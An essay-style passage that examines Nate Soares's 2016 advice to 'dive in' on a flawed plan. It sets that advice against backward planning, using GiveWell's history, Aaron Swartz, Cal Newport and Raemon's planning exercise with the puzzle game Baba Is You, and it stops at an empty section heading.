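# Nate Soares's "Dive in": starting on a flawed plan versus planning first

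## How Soares came to the advice

*Dive in* is a short essay that Nate Soares, an American AI safety researcher, published on his blog, *Minding Our Way*, in the spring of 2016. It is for people who want to do something important but cannot settle on what. Soares advises them to commit to the best concrete plan they can come up with, even if it is a bad one, and correct it as they learn from experience. By concrete, he means that the plan has specific steps they could begin now. Others recommend nearly the reverse order, which is to start from the goal, work backward step by step, and act on reaching a step that can be taken today.

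When he wrote the essay, Soares was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI works on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Before joining, Soares had studied economics and computer science, worked as a software engineer at Google, and taught himself the relevant mathematics in his spare time.

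He told that story himself on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where he posts as So8res. The long version is *On saving the world* (2014), the last in a series of posts about his productivity. A shorter piece, *On learning difficult things* (2013), is a set of notes on studying alone. Both predate "Dive in" by at least two years, so Soares was not shaping his account to support the essay, and he warned readers of the 2014 post that it contained no techniques to emulate. Still, both are his own recollections, written when things had just turned out well for him.

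### A plan at fourteen

Soares grew up Catholic in a village of about 1,200 people. At eight he asked his priest how he could do something for God, and the fuss the adults made over him puzzled him. He wondered why nobody was doing more if they believed what they recited every week. He concluded that many people hold beliefs they aren't willing to act on. The people he addresses in "Dive in" have a milder version of this problem, in that they would like to act but can't convince themselves that any particular action is worth it.

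Soares decided to save the world at fourteen, when a class taught him how the US government works. He had been programming for about a year and a half and expected a constitution to be designed as economically as a program, but he found an arbitrary mess. He assumed that any direct fix a ninth-grader proposed would backfire, so the first reform he wanted was a system for trying many changes in parallel and keeping the ones that worked. He did not expect to succeed, but he reasoned that if everyone who got as far as he did gave up because the odds were hopeless, the one-in-a-million person who could succeed would never try.

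In 2005 a teacher gave him *Ishmael*, a novel by Daniel Quinn, and his ambition grew from reforming governments to designing an ideal social system, or more exactly, one that would start out imperfect and ratchet itself toward something better. The work was dangerous, he writes in *On saving the world*, because "there was no feedback loop". Feedback here means learning from the results of an action whether the plan is right, and a teenager's design for a society has no results. He would settle on an idea for a few months, declare it perfect, and then find a fatal flaw. After many rounds of this he noticed that the flaws had usually been visible in advance, and that he had been explaining them away.

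"Dive in" seems to have grown out of those years. Soares had a goal and worked at it, but nothing outside his own thinking could prove him wrong.

In college, Soares made a small correction of the kind he would later recommend. He had decided against studying mathematics because he thought saving the world would take charisma, political connections and an understanding of how the major governments run. He went to Washington, D.C., to study political science, with computer science as a fallback. His high school had no economics classes, so he didn't know the field existed, and he expected political science to explain the world economy. It turned out to be about politicians. But enrolling in it led him to a required introductory economics course, where he found what he had been looking for, and he changed his major. He took much longer to correct his decision to skip mathematics, and eventually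 had to make up for it outside working hours.

Soares learned less from other contact with the world. He constantly explained his ideas to people in the hope of criticism, but hardly any of them understood enough to offer it. They got stuck three or four points before the interesting part, or thought he was attacking their politics. A few friends who knew some economics could find real flaws, and he came to value those friends highly. His experience complicates the view that people who engage with the world will have their mistakes corrected.

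He also tried three technology startups. Two failed, and he and his partners closed the third, which was healthier, because they expected to earn less from it than from an industry salary. By then he thought his social design was finished and the remaining problem was persuading people. After work at Google he started a book of cheap changes to the existing system of government, the first of a planned series, and a website called simplifience, meant to teach the habits of mind people would need to follow him.

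The website changed his life in a way he hadn't intended. While researching it, he kept finding articles on LessWrong that made his points better than he could. They were from the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. He says he took an embarrassingly long time to pay proper attention to them, because at first he read only the parts close to ideas he already had. When he read the rest, he learned about the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design until it far surpasses human intelligence. He also realized that in nearly a decade he had never asked whether designing better social systems was the best thing he could be doing. He had not thought about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future.

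This lends some support to the later advice. Soares found LessWrong because he was building something, and if he had waited at home for a better plan, he might never have had a reason to search for those articles. But he counts nine years of fumbling between the decision at fourteen and the discovery, and neither the failed companies nor the baffled listeners led him to the question that mattered most. He came to it by reading, which someone who has not started on a plan can also do. "Dive in" tells readers to execute a plan as hard as they can, but Soares describes his own project in those years as something like an unusual hobby, carried on beside an ordinary life that most of his friends would not have connected with it. For one year he burned out, wrote the whole idea off and went to study abroad.

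What he did next fits the essay's title even less well, because the largest change of course in his story included a long period of deliberate thinking with almost no action. After losing his old plan, he did not leap into a new one. He was afraid of taking up the second big problem he met merely because it was larger than the first, and he knew that learning about AI from Yudkowsky had biased him toward Yudkowsky's view. So he started over, read a lot, and spent many months weighing the evidence. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI.

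### Ten weeks with MIRI's reading list

Then he moved fast. MIRI had a course list, a set of subjects and textbooks for people who wanted to contribute to its research, and Soares began working through it alone and reviewing the books on LessWrong as he finished them. He wrote *On learning difficult things* about ten weeks in. By that point he had been through *Basic Category Theory* and *Naïve Set Theory*, which gave him little trouble, and *Model Theory*, which gave him a great deal. (Model theory studies how statements in a formal language relate to the mathematical structures that make them true.)

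Soares started *Model Theory* with a basic familiarity with logic but no practice in it. He writes that the two easier books had made him overconfident, and that "I should have read a formal logic textbook before diving in". For the first time in his life, he read a textbook chapter and it made no sense to him. Each chapter took about three passes. On the first, he looked up words and symbols and checked proofs line by line, which convinced him of the results but didn't tell him why they were there. On the second, he understood what the theorems meant. Only on the third did he understand what problem the theory solved and why anyone would state those theorems rather than others.

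Soares studied for only 30 to 50 percent of the time he had set aside, compared with a usual rate that he guessed was around 80 percent. Sometimes he felt wide awake but could no longer follow a simple proof. When he finished a chapter and could not do the exercises, he wrote an explanation of the material in a text file, sketching the proofs in his own words, and that often made the problems easy.

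Looking back, Soares thought skipping the logic book was an efficient way to learn model theory and strengthen his logic at the same time, but he would not wish the experience on anyone else. He found the logic textbook he picked up afterwards "a cakewalk". That is weak evidence that skipping ahead was efficient, since an introductory book should feel easy to someone who has just struggled through a harder one. He did not know how long the two books would have taken him in the usual order, and nobody can work it out from his notes.

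His main piece of advice in those notes is to study with a friend. When he got stuck, it was usually on something stupid, such as a misread word or a concept he had misremembered from earlier in the book, and another person could have corrected him in ten seconds. Alone, he reread everything and lost hours. Question-and-answer sites for mathematics helped less than he had expected because he had to explain so much context before he could ask. Soares thought the friend need not know more than the student, as long as the two make different mistakes. He missed the tight feedback loop most about college, and he admitted that he had not yet found a study partner himself.

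So Soares was already concerned with feedback in 2013, well before the essay, and his concern then was more specific than the essay's. He had learned that being in the middle of a hard task does not guarantee quick correction, and that someone has to be close enough to see the error.

The months of study fit the advice even less well. They led most directly to MIRI, whose staff he joined in 2014, but people who already worked on the problem had made the plan he followed, and it was not a bad plan. They had decided which subjects a newcomer should learn and which books to use. Soares worked fast and stubbornly, and he chose to take one book too early, but he did not have to find out by trial and error that set theory would be useful to MIRI and that political science would not. A reader who wants to copy him but has no such list is in a different position, much closer to that of the fourteen-year-old.

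"Dive in" itself contains very little of this. Soares writes that he has no great answer to the question of which fray to leap into, or how. He had tried many times, and "most of the time, I bounced off". Two of his sample plans do look familiar, though. One is to become a senator's aide and work upward from there. The other is to read the AI papers from every subfield and then make the first human-level AI safe more or less single-handed.

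### Where and when the essay appeared

Soares wrote "Dive in" after his 2014 productivity posts, which cover some of the same ground. In April 2015 he began a long series about motivation on his blog. The LessWrong copy of the opening post, So8res's *Replacing guilt* (2015), is dated 19 April. He wanted to help people who drive themselves by guilt or shame find a healthier and stronger motive. He first addressed "listless guilt", the vague guilt of someone who wants something worthwhile to do and hasn't found it. That person is recognisably the reader he had in mind for "Dive in" a year later.

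The series ran for nearly a year, and the blog lists "Dive in" after its conclusion. The essay also follows Soares's *You're allowed to be inconsistent* (2016), dated 27 March 2016, with "Conviction without self-deception" and "Deliberate Once" listed between them. The order is probably intentional, since "Dive in" begins with a remedy in three parts: to feel conviction under uncertainty, to weigh one's options so thoroughly that the urge to reopen the question goes away, and to find good things to do by getting one's hands dirty. The titles of the two essays just before it match the first two parts, and "Dive in" takes up the third.

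Soares published "Dive in" no later than 13 June 2016, when a reader posting as Tessa A put a copy on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. She had done the same with "Deliberate Once" on 23 May, according to the forum's listing around its *Accomplishments Open Thread* (2016). If she was copying the posts soon after they came out, "Dive in" appeared in late May or the first half of June. The firm limits are 27 March and 13 June.

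Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015, and the *EA Newsletter* (2017) still gives him that title in an item about his talk on smarter-than-human AI at Google, his former employer. MIRI was then mainly a technical research group. It has since concluded that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time, and it now puts much of its effort into persuading governments and the public to stop the race toward superhuman AI. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes that case to general readers.

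## The case for starting on a flawed plan

"Dive in" assumes that its readers can already stick with a choice, rather than reconsidering it every week, and can commit fully to a plan that will probably fail. Soares had just written a post about each of these problems, and a reader who skips them can easily mistake "Dive in" for advice to act without thinking.

### Conviction at 17 percent

In *Conviction without self-deception* (2016), Soares describes two swimmers about to start a ten-person race. One knows how the field compares and has a 17 percent chance of winning. The other has ignored the odds and feels certain of victory. Most people would expect the certain swimmer to push harder, so honesty about the odds seems to slow the other one down. Soares imagines two responses from people who care about reasoning. A beginner accepts the loss and says that rationality is for people who would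 rather know the truth than win races. Someone with more practice says that rationality is about winning, so the swimmer should believe whatever makes them faster.

Soares rejects both answers. He thinks the second swimmer's advantage is a feeling, perhaps a faster heartbeat and more focused thoughts, which the informed swimmer can also have while still expecting to lose. When he starts to feel excited, he mostly leaves the excitement alone, where someone else might crush it by thinking that the attempt will probably fail.

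Soares's only evidence that people can do this is his own experience, and he says the method varies a lot from person to person. A race is also an easy case, because the swimmer has nothing left to decide and the race will be over in minutes. Someone three years into a career plan has to keep judging whether the plan is failing, and feeling certain could make that harder. Soares partly concedes this. He had the same feeling as a child in arguments with his brother, when his judgment was often poor, and he still distrusts the feeling in similar situations.

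### Deliberating once

"Deliberate Once" is for people who are already doing something, such as a doctorate or a startup, and keep wondering whether they should be doing something else. Soares tells them to think hard once, choose, and not reconsider until they learn something that would have changed the answer.

Soares asks his readers to do a good deal of thinking. He says they should get the obvious advice from people they trust and actually follow it. They should describe the problem before they describe solutions, then brainstorm many solutions. If the decision depends on a fact they don't know, they should include an experiment to find it out among their options. They should estimate how likely each outcome is and how good it would be, and use these estimates to calculate an expected value. Then they should throw the numbers away and consult their intuitions, which the exercise will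 have changed.

People will still have doubts after they start, and Soares wants them to respond according to the kind of doubt. Some doubts come only from uncertainty, whether or not the person can see anything better to do. He calls these "commitment-aversion thoughts" and considers them mostly mistaken, since everybody acts under uncertainty. Other doubts come from new evidence. Someone three months into an economics doctorate may notice that they have made almost no progress, or hear from a friend how much programmers earn. Soares calls this an "abort notice", and says the person should change course or deliberate again rather than stay on merely because of the time already spent. He also describes "confusion pings", vague feelings that the original reasoning went wrong somewhere the person cannot yet identify.

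A confusion ping can feel just like fear of commitment, so the rule is harder to follow than the post's title suggests. Soares tells readers who feel nervous to check first for confusion by looking for a factor they have ignored or underweighted. He had spent his teens explaining away flaws in his designs for society, so he knew the harm in silencing that kind of doubt. If readers find nothing, the remaining question is whether they could now choose enough better than before to justify the time spent deliberating again.

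### Alice and Bob

"Dive in" then considers where good plans come from. Soares imagines two high school students who want to change the world. Alice plans to work for one company to gain a skill that makes her attractive to a second, rise there until she has the clout to join a United Nations committee, and eventually become president of the United Nations. Bob tells her that the plan is stupid and that the UN has no real power. He intends to improve his general ability to change the world and wait for a better plan to appear.

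Soares thinks Bob is right about the plan, but he still bets that Alice will do more good in the long run. As she works her way up, she will run into obstacles, meet other enthusiastic people, and have dozens of chances to notice that her plan is bad. If she is good enough at changing her mind, she will replace it. Bob doesn't get this feedback at home. Soares says the only method he knows for finding good plans is to take a bad one and "slam it into the world".

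This comparison is unfair to Bob. He said he would improve his abilities, which normally takes a job, a course or a project, and any of those would bring him into contact with the world. Yet when Soares places his bet, he describes Bob as sitting indoors. If Bob took the same first job as Alice, with no thought of the UN, he would have many of the same experiences. Alice would still have one advantage, which Soares doesn't spell out. She expects the job to lead somewhere in particular, so she can notice when it doesn't.

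Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is one of Soares's two real-life examples, yet his career advice supports a more active version of Bob. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, reports in its notes to a podcast interview that Karnofsky prefers to tell people to build aptitudes. He worries that someone following a set path toward a pressing problem can't get a reliable signal about whether they have chosen the right cause or the right job. Alice has this difficulty, because she will soon learn from her first job whether she is good at the work but will learn very little about whether the UN is worth leading.

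Soares's own example is GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. By 2016 they were also running the Open Philanthropy Project, which looked for riskier and, in Soares's view, much more valuable ways to give money away. Soares writes that someone could have told them in 2006 that animal suffering or threats to humanity's survival mattered more than poverty. That person might have been right but still would not have helped. Hassenfeld and Karnofsky saw that charity evaluation was bad and started working on it, so they were the ones who learned the field, gained credibility and found better things to do.

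### The instruction and its limits

Soares doesn't mind if the first plan isn't even feasible, because he expects it to change quickly once a person starts on it. One of his example plans is to become a project manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, find out who really makes the decisions, and follow that trail. If insiders guard the power there too well, the person can change tactics with better contacts and a better idea of where else to go. Someone who finds that they can't understand AI research from papers alone might apprentice themselves to researchers, and this second plan can be as bad as the first.

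In another post, published as So8res, Soares praises people who commit fully to the best path they have, then change their whole life as soon as a better one appears. Switching is easier with some plans than with others. Another sample plan in "Dive in" starts with a biology PhD, so that the person can open a gene-editing lab and work on enhancing human intelligence. It could take years to learn that this plan was a mistake, and a half-finished doctorate is worth much less than a finished one. Soares doesn't discuss what people lose by switching.

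Soares also acknowledges that most of the outcome depends on luck, timing and whether people hold themselves back, and that many plans will fail. He says people need at least a minimal ability to change their minds. He thinks a good first plan helps, though less than many people expect. He suggests getting help with it at a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills.

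Some of these admissions weaken his case more than he acknowledges. Alice can only learn from the dozens of obstacles on the way up if somebody hires her, and Soares, most of whose attempts failed, usually didn't get that far. And if outcomes depend mostly on luck, one famous success is poor evidence for the method behind it.

### A third student

Alice has a plan and acts on it, while Bob has no plan and waits. If Alice does better, the comparison can't show how much of her success came from having a plan and how much from acting. It also leaves out a third student, who hears Bob's objection, spends a month looking into it, settles on a better plan and then works as hard as Alice. This student starts a month later but gets as much feedback as she does. An afternoon might have been enough for Alice to learn that a secretary-general runs the UN, and that the only president she could plausibly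 have in mind, that of the General Assembly, serves for one year.

"Deliberate Once" describes most of what this student does. Soares makes hard deliberation the second part of his remedy, so someone who follows all of his advice will think seriously, choose, act and revise. Alice, the essay's heroine, seems not to have followed his advice to deliberate, since Bob refutes her plan in a couple of sentences.

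Soares asks people to rank the actions open to them and take the best, even if none is good. Someone who plans backward from the goal would still disagree, because they would first want a believable route from that action to the goal. Soares also doesn't say how long to deliberate. The five-minute timers in "Deliberate Once" suggest an afternoon or a weekend, but he took many months over his own move into AI.

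Soares's boldest claim is that the quality of the first plan matters much less than people expect. The example of Alice and Bob can't support it, because Bob has no plan to compare with hers. Soares would need to compare Alice with the third student, and he never does. GiveWell's founders were a lot like the third student.

### What GiveWell's founders did

Karnofsky and Hassenfeld started gradually. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky recalls that he wanted to give to charity and hoped to find a website that would tell him where. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, he and Hassenfeld belonged to a group of eight friends in finance who looked into charities in their spare time. Each took a problem, such as malaria or microfinance, and questioned the charities working on it. GiveWell's *Announcing the Clear Fund* (2007) dates the goal to the previous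 August and says they started it as a hobby, then considered a site that thousands of volunteers could build up, like Wikipedia. They finally decided that charities would answer hard questions only if they could win a grant. Karnofsky left his job in April 2007, about eight months after they began.

By then GiveWell's founders had written *The Case for the Clear Fund*, a business plan of more than eighty pages. It includes a survey of existing charity evaluators and foundations, a map of the causes that large US charities work on, and a budget of $472,883. The founders chose seven causes from that map for the first year and set aside animal welfare, research and political advocacy. They left out research and advocacy partly because, they said, such programs are the hardest to evaluate. So a critic who brought up animals would have been raising a cause the founders had already considered and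 excluded.

The plan was inaccurate despite all this planning, which supports Soares's case. GiveWell's *Go time* (2007) reports that by July the seven causes had become five, the grants had shrunk from $50,000 to $25,000 each, and the year's budget was about $240,000. In GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board of Directors*, a report to the board, the founders called their original projections "pretty much complete guesses". The research took about twice as long as they had expected.

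Soares also gets the starting point wrong. He says the founders were considering an evaluator specifically for global poverty and health charities, but four of the seven causes in the business plan, and three of the final five, were about helping people in New York City. The founders narrowed their focus to global health after looking at the evidence. In *Changes to research agenda* (January 2009), Karnofsky gave education programs lower priority than health because health had by far the most compelling record of improving lives. This is a better example of a flawed plan improving through use than Soares's version.

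It is less clear that contact with the world caused the improvement. GiveWell's review of its first year, *Year 1*, reports that 136 charities applied and that many supplied details nobody could find on their websites. The founders had also hoped that applicants would steer them to the most relevant research, but they mostly didn't. Much of the most useful information came from academic studies that GiveWell found by itself. "Diving in", Karnofsky's July 2007 post on GiveWell's blog, is about reading up on the five causes as fast as he could, which Bob could have done at home.

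But he would have had less reason to finish it. The founders had promised to award grants and explain them in public. They told their board that writing up decisions for outsiders made them think harder and change their minds. According to GiveWell's blog, they reversed their position on two of the three causes put to a vote at a board meeting that December. Having a deadline and an audience seems to have helped them at least as much as running into obstacles did.

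Commitment also had drawbacks that Soares leaves out. GiveWell had promised one grant per cause, so it had to fund the best applicant in global poverty despite having very low confidence in all of them, while a stronger runner-up in the saving-lives cause got nothing. In 2009 Karnofsky kept economic empowerment on the agenda because GiveWell already had $250,000 to give in that area. Pushing a plan as hard as possible can also hurt it. In late 2007 Karnofsky admitted to promoting GiveWell under a false identity, which he blamed on a lapse of judgment while he was short of sleep and "running around like a madman". The first-year review gives publicity a C and calls the damage to GiveWell's reputation justified.

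The later history fits Soares's account better. In *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, Karnofsky (2012) explains that GiveWell had expected charities to set their own agendas and look for funders to support them. Instead, charities kept asking what GiveWell wanted to fund. After several years of searching, he expected to find few new charities that met the original standard. He considered holding out until more appeared, which is more or less Bob's strategy, but decided that this would waste too much potential. He probably could not have learned all this without trying to give money away.

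Open Philanthropy began with a lucky meeting. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz met GiveWell in 2011 while looking for guidance as they set up their foundation, Good Ventures. Soares would point out that GiveWell had to exist for that meeting to happen. But the new project then spent years on the sort of question he says GiveWell's founders did not agonize over. It compared causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were, on the view that choosing a problem is arguably a philanthropist's most important decision. It began exploring global catastrophic risks in 2013, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and had directed over $4 billion by mid-2025, a few months before it was renamed Coefficient Giving. GiveWell continued to work on global health, and it reports that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's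 recommendations in 2026. So the GiveWell founders' first project did not turn out to be a mistake they had to abandon.

Soares picked this example in 2016, when he already knew how it had turned out. Other people must have left good jobs in 2007 with a concrete plan and plenty of energy, but people rarely write essays about the ones who ran out of money. The one success Soares gives doesn't show whether starting early helps. To learn that, someone would have to follow a group of starters and a group of planners from the beginning and count the failures in both.

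## The case for planning backward from the goal

People who favor planning first mostly recommend backchaining to a student who wants a better plan than Alice's. The student starts from the goal, asks what would have to be true just before it, then just before that, and continues back to something they can do today. If a step could come about in several ways, they note each one and follow the most promising. Charities and foundations call the finished chain a theory of change. In *Theory of Change* (2016), the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan tells new philanthropists to include the people the plan depends on, what each must do, and why they are likely to do it.

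In *Theory of Change* (2010), the programmer and political activist Aaron Swartz contrasts planning backward from a goal with a "theory of action", which starts from what a person already knows how to do. Under a theory of action, someone who wants a smaller US defense budget writes a blog post if they have a blog, or a book if they write books. Swartz instead works back from the budget, which shrinks if Congress passes a smaller one and the president signs it. Politicians might support that because they think it is right, because it helps them get reelected, or because of peer pressure. Taking the first reason, he argues that a stranger who met Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, in a hallway would not persuade her, because she would have no reason to trust them. So the next step is to find out whom politicians do trust, and what would persuade those people.

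Swartz admits that it can take a long time to work back from a goal to an action, and he wouldn't do it for a blog post. He is thinking of Washington organizations that spend millions of dollars a year without asking how the money will achieve their goals. In another post, *A Theory of Change*, he says that most campaigns have a couple of steps at the beginning, such as writing to a newspaper, and a couple at the end, such as switching to clean energy, but seem to have no plan for getting from one to the other.

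### Alice's plan on paper

Alice's plan has plenty of steps in the middle, but it depends on a miracle at the end, when she has become president of the United Nations and will somehow be able to make a real difference.

To work backward, Alice first has to specify the difference she wants to make. Suppose she wants fewer people to die in wars, a goal that suits her plan better than most, since governments founded the UN largely to prevent war. Governments and armed groups might fight less because they settle their disputes, or because outsiders would punish them for fighting. Alice explores the second possibility. The UN can order its members to impose sanctions, and it can authorize force, but only through the Security Council. A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. So she needs those five governments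 to support or at least tolerate the measure, which depends on their leaders, advisers, allies and voters.

The president of the General Assembly is not part of this chain. The Assembly can recommend, but not compel, action against a country that starts a war, and its president mostly runs the meetings. A secretary-general can bring a conflict to the Council's attention and offer to mediate, but has no vote there, and any permanent member can veto a candidate for the job. Alice's plan therefore fails at its last step, and she can find this out before she applies to her first company.

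The middle of her plan also fails. If she asks who fills the seats on UN committees, she will learn that governments mostly do, by sending diplomats or nominating experts, so rising through a company is an indirect way to get chosen.

Alice does better when she goes back to the other possibility, that the two sides settle. Settlements often need mediators whom both sides will talk to. Mediators need staff who know the region and its languages, and Alice can start learning a language this week. This plan may be wrong too, since she may be bad at languages or mediators may matter less than she thinks. But she has dropped her plan to become UN president after a few days of reading, whereas Soares expects her to discover its flaws while she struggles up the ranks.

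To backchain, she has to ask whether each step really needs the one before it, and whether something else would work better. Writing her old plan in reverse would not have been enough. "To make a difference I must be president, and to be president I must get onto a committee" looks like backchaining, but she would still have chosen every step by working forward.

People who want to change the world often don't plan backward from their goal, according to the LessWrong post *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action*. They choose whichever life path most resembles helping from those they already think of as open to them. The sample plans in *Dive in* are open to the same criticism. Senator's aide, biology PhD student and DARPA project manager are all recognizable jobs for ambitious people, and Soares doesn't ask his readers to check whether the jobs would lead to their goals.

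### The cost of starting too readily

Soares doesn't worry much about a bad first plan, because he expects people to replace it. But Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work and study, argues in *Dangerous Ideas* that people who switch pursuits with every burst of enthusiasm never put enough into one to become very good at it. He borrows the comedian Steve Martin's idea of diligence, which means working at one thing for a long time and ignoring others. Newport therefore tells readers to resist starting until they have spent at least a month, and perhaps years, reading about a field, meeting people in it and trying small experiments, and know why some people succeed there and others don't. Even then, he says, they should start only if they keep coming back to the idea.

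Newport also distrusts successful people's advice to get started, because many others started too but gave up, and they aren't invited to give talks. He says that if you interviewed the people who got rich fastest in the past year, you would mostly meet lottery winners and might conclude that you should buy tickets. The same objection applies to the GiveWell example in "Dive in".

But Newport's evidence has a similar problem. He says he has watched people succeed and fail, and that those who succeeded had usually immersed themselves in a field first. He gives no numbers, and he can't easily count the people who immersed themselves and never started. In the comments he admits he doesn't know how to tell an idea that is still maturing from one he is just putting off.

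A commenter named Scott objects that starting a blog is free. He would rather waste six months trying to blog than spend them researching blogs, because research would teach him less and give him no chance of success. Newport replies that he is writing for people who want a rare level of skill, and that even a free project takes time and attention. He accepts small experiments as a way to decide what to commit to, and thinks a small blog might count as one. This brings him closer to Soares, although a reader who followed Soares through several careers would start each one as a beginner.

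Scott Young, who writes about learning, makes a more modest case in *Unpopular Opinion* (2019). He thinks most people prepare too little but don't realize it because they confuse preparing with daydreaming. Someone who is preparing writes down methods on paper, looks for conflicts in their calendar, and works out what books, money or help they will need. Sometimes they discover that they don't want the goal enough to do the work, which Young thinks is good to learn early. He suggests that people who keep putting off the start should set a date and begin then, even if they haven't finished their research.

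Young spent six months researching part-time for his MIT Challenge, an attempt to complete the university's computer science curriculum in a year, and about nine months preparing for a year without speaking English. Both projects suit planning backward unusually well. MIT publishes its course materials, and millions of people have learned a foreign language, so Young could find out in advance roughly what the work involved, which is harder to do for a goal like changing the world because it has no published curriculum.

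### When results come late or mislead

Planning matters more when people can't count on experience to correct their mistakes. AI alignment is an extreme case. A method that works on today's AI systems may fail on much more capable ones, and researchers can't test it on those until someone builds them.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. The joke is also an objection to Soares's advice, because a researcher who dives in will get plenty of feedback on the problems where it is easy to get, and may spend years improving at those without approaching the one that matters. Richard Ngo thinks something worse happened. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers played a major role in making AI more capable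 over the past decade, and so helped the leading companies toward the technology the researchers were worried about.

Soares has come to judge alignment research in a similar way. In a later post, he asks whether current proposals deal with what he considers a hard part of the problem, when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behavior does not. He starts from what success would require and checks each plan against it. He does not assume that people with a bad proposal will find a better one by working on it.

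### Raemon's puzzle exercise

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, has tried to train people to plan when feedback is poor. He agrees with Soares that people usually solve hard problems by trying things, and that five minutes of doing so can show that a lot of thinking went in the wrong direction. But some experiments take years or give unclear results, and sometimes the first attempt has to work.

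Raemon's *Exercise* uses *Baba Is You*, a computer game in which the player pushes blocks around a grid, and some of the blocks have words on them that make up the rules. People normally solve a level by moving things and watching what happens. Raemon has them look at a level they have never played and write a complete plan before they move, guessing how any unfamiliar parts behave. They estimate how likely each step is to go as expected, think about how it might surprise them, and change the plan if one of the surprises seems more likely. Then they carry out the plan. After three serious attempts, they may play however they like. The exercise takes two to three hours, and Raemon had tested it on about six people, including himself, when he posted the instructions.

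In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), he described three junior alignment researchers who did the exercise, each in a separate session with him. Two were new to the game and solved the first couple of levels before they reached a harder one. The third had played before and started near where he had left off. Each looked at the level for a while and decided it was basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They didn't really believe the assumption, but they put its probability at about 70 percent. It was false, and the plan failed. Each then tried two more assumptions, one at a time, with about the same confidence, and failed both times. All nine predictions were wrong. One person went down to 60 percent once, and nobody else lowered their estimate. If 70 percent had been about right, someone would fail three times in a row less than 3 percent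 of the time.

Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group, whose members were also overconfident and felt 90 percent sure of plans that failed. A later group, which included more experienced AI safety people and several pessimists, did better. One person solved the level on the first try. Another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. Someone else made three attempts, giving each about a 50 percent chance, and had expected surprises but not the ones that came. This person left unsure whether to believe in long-term planning.

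Soares could use these results to support his argument. The players had plenty of time, a tiny world to understand and a designer's guarantee that a solution existed, yet most of their untested plans failed. If they had been allowed to push a few blocks, they might have found out within seconds that their assumptions were false.

But the three junior researchers also did much of what Soares recommends. They had a concrete plan, carried it out, and replaced it when it failed. They had even noticed the weak assumption, but gave it 70 percent because they couldn't see how to win without it. When it turned out to be false, they changed the assumption but hardly lowered their confidence. Soares relies on people to learn from failure, and these researchers learned little about their own planning even when the failures were clear and came within a single session. Alice's failures would be years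 apart, and she would get promotions in between.

The players' reasoning was less foolish in a game than it would be elsewhere. The level has a solution, so a player who has ruled out everything else can fairly conclude that the remaining assumption is true, though these players had ruled out much less than they thought. Someone with a plan to change the world has no guarantee that a solution is within reach. The exercise also involved only a handful of people, and Raemon didn't compare them with others who solved the same levels by experimenting, so it can't show which approach works better.

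Raemon thinks his practice with puzzles supports backchaining. In *Baba Is You*, the objects that are easiest to move are often decoys. Moving them gives the player new options but not the ones needed to win, and he often found it faster to start from the end. On a problem from *Thinking Physics*, a puzzle book, he tried several approaches and felt productive, then got the wrong answer. He grants that puzzles are more deliberately counterintuitive than life. Still, he feels more optimistic about alignment researchers who have worked out everything that would have to go right for their research to pay off.

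### What a beginner doesn't know

Alice can work backward only if she knows, or can find out, what leads to what. Swartz could work backward from the defense budget to the people politicians trust because he knew something about Congress. A high school student might stop at the wrong place or leave out the best option, and she couldn't tell from the plan itself.

Swartz also used backchaining to plan a bestseller, by asking what makes people buy books and how to convince them that a book meets their needs. He was still writing the book, so the example doesn't show that the method worked. Even an expert can reach a step they don't know how to do. Seth Finkelstein, in a comment on Swartz's post, says the chain may end in "nobody knows how to do it". Another commenter, Warren Yoder, who works for nonprofits, found this useful. His theory of change had led him to a missing piece that no one had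 managed to supply, and he would rather try to supply it and fail than repeat what didn't work.

Distant goals are also hard to plan backward from because so many routes could lead to them. Chess players try to win pieces and keep their king safe until the end is close enough to plan, rather than choosing the final checkmate at the start and working back from it. Bob's intention to improve his general abilities makes more sense for the same reason. People can also work back carefully from the wrong ending. Before the Second World War, Japan's navy built its strategy around one decisive battle between fleets and neglected to protect the merchant ships the country depended on.

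Students of alignment face this problem when they choose what to learn. Soares had MIRI's course list to follow. Wentworth's *Study Guide* offers another list, which is deliberately broad because he doesn't expect the obviously relevant tools to be enough. If they were, he argues, people would understand alignment by now. He recommends learning a little about many fields, including economics, biology and control theory, because people learn the most from their first exposure or two to a subject. He says his own main ideas about alignment came from many different places.

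Wentworth warns that this much study isn't for people who already struggle with a normal course load. He suggests that students keep a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them, so they still know what the tools are for.

Alice can use an incomplete chain in much the same way. She can see that her plan depends on a ceasefire without knowing how ceasefires come about, and she can ask someone who has negotiated one.

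## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Hardly anyone argued with Soares in public. The EA Forum's copy of *Dive in* has no comments and 10 karma (the forum's tally of readers' votes). Three years later, a LessWrong user quoted two paragraphs of the essay with approval in the comments on Davis Kingsley's *Go Do Something* (2019). Commenters in the same discussion raised some of the best objections to Soares's advice, though they were responding to Kingsley.

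Kingsley's post is about people who try to reason better by studying alone before they join any real project. He had seen this do little good and sometimes cause harm, because people without feedback drift toward strange and unsound ideas. Soares fit this description well as a teenager, when he spent years perfecting a society on paper. Kingsley told such people to practice on real projects instead.

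### Approval, failed attempts and busywork

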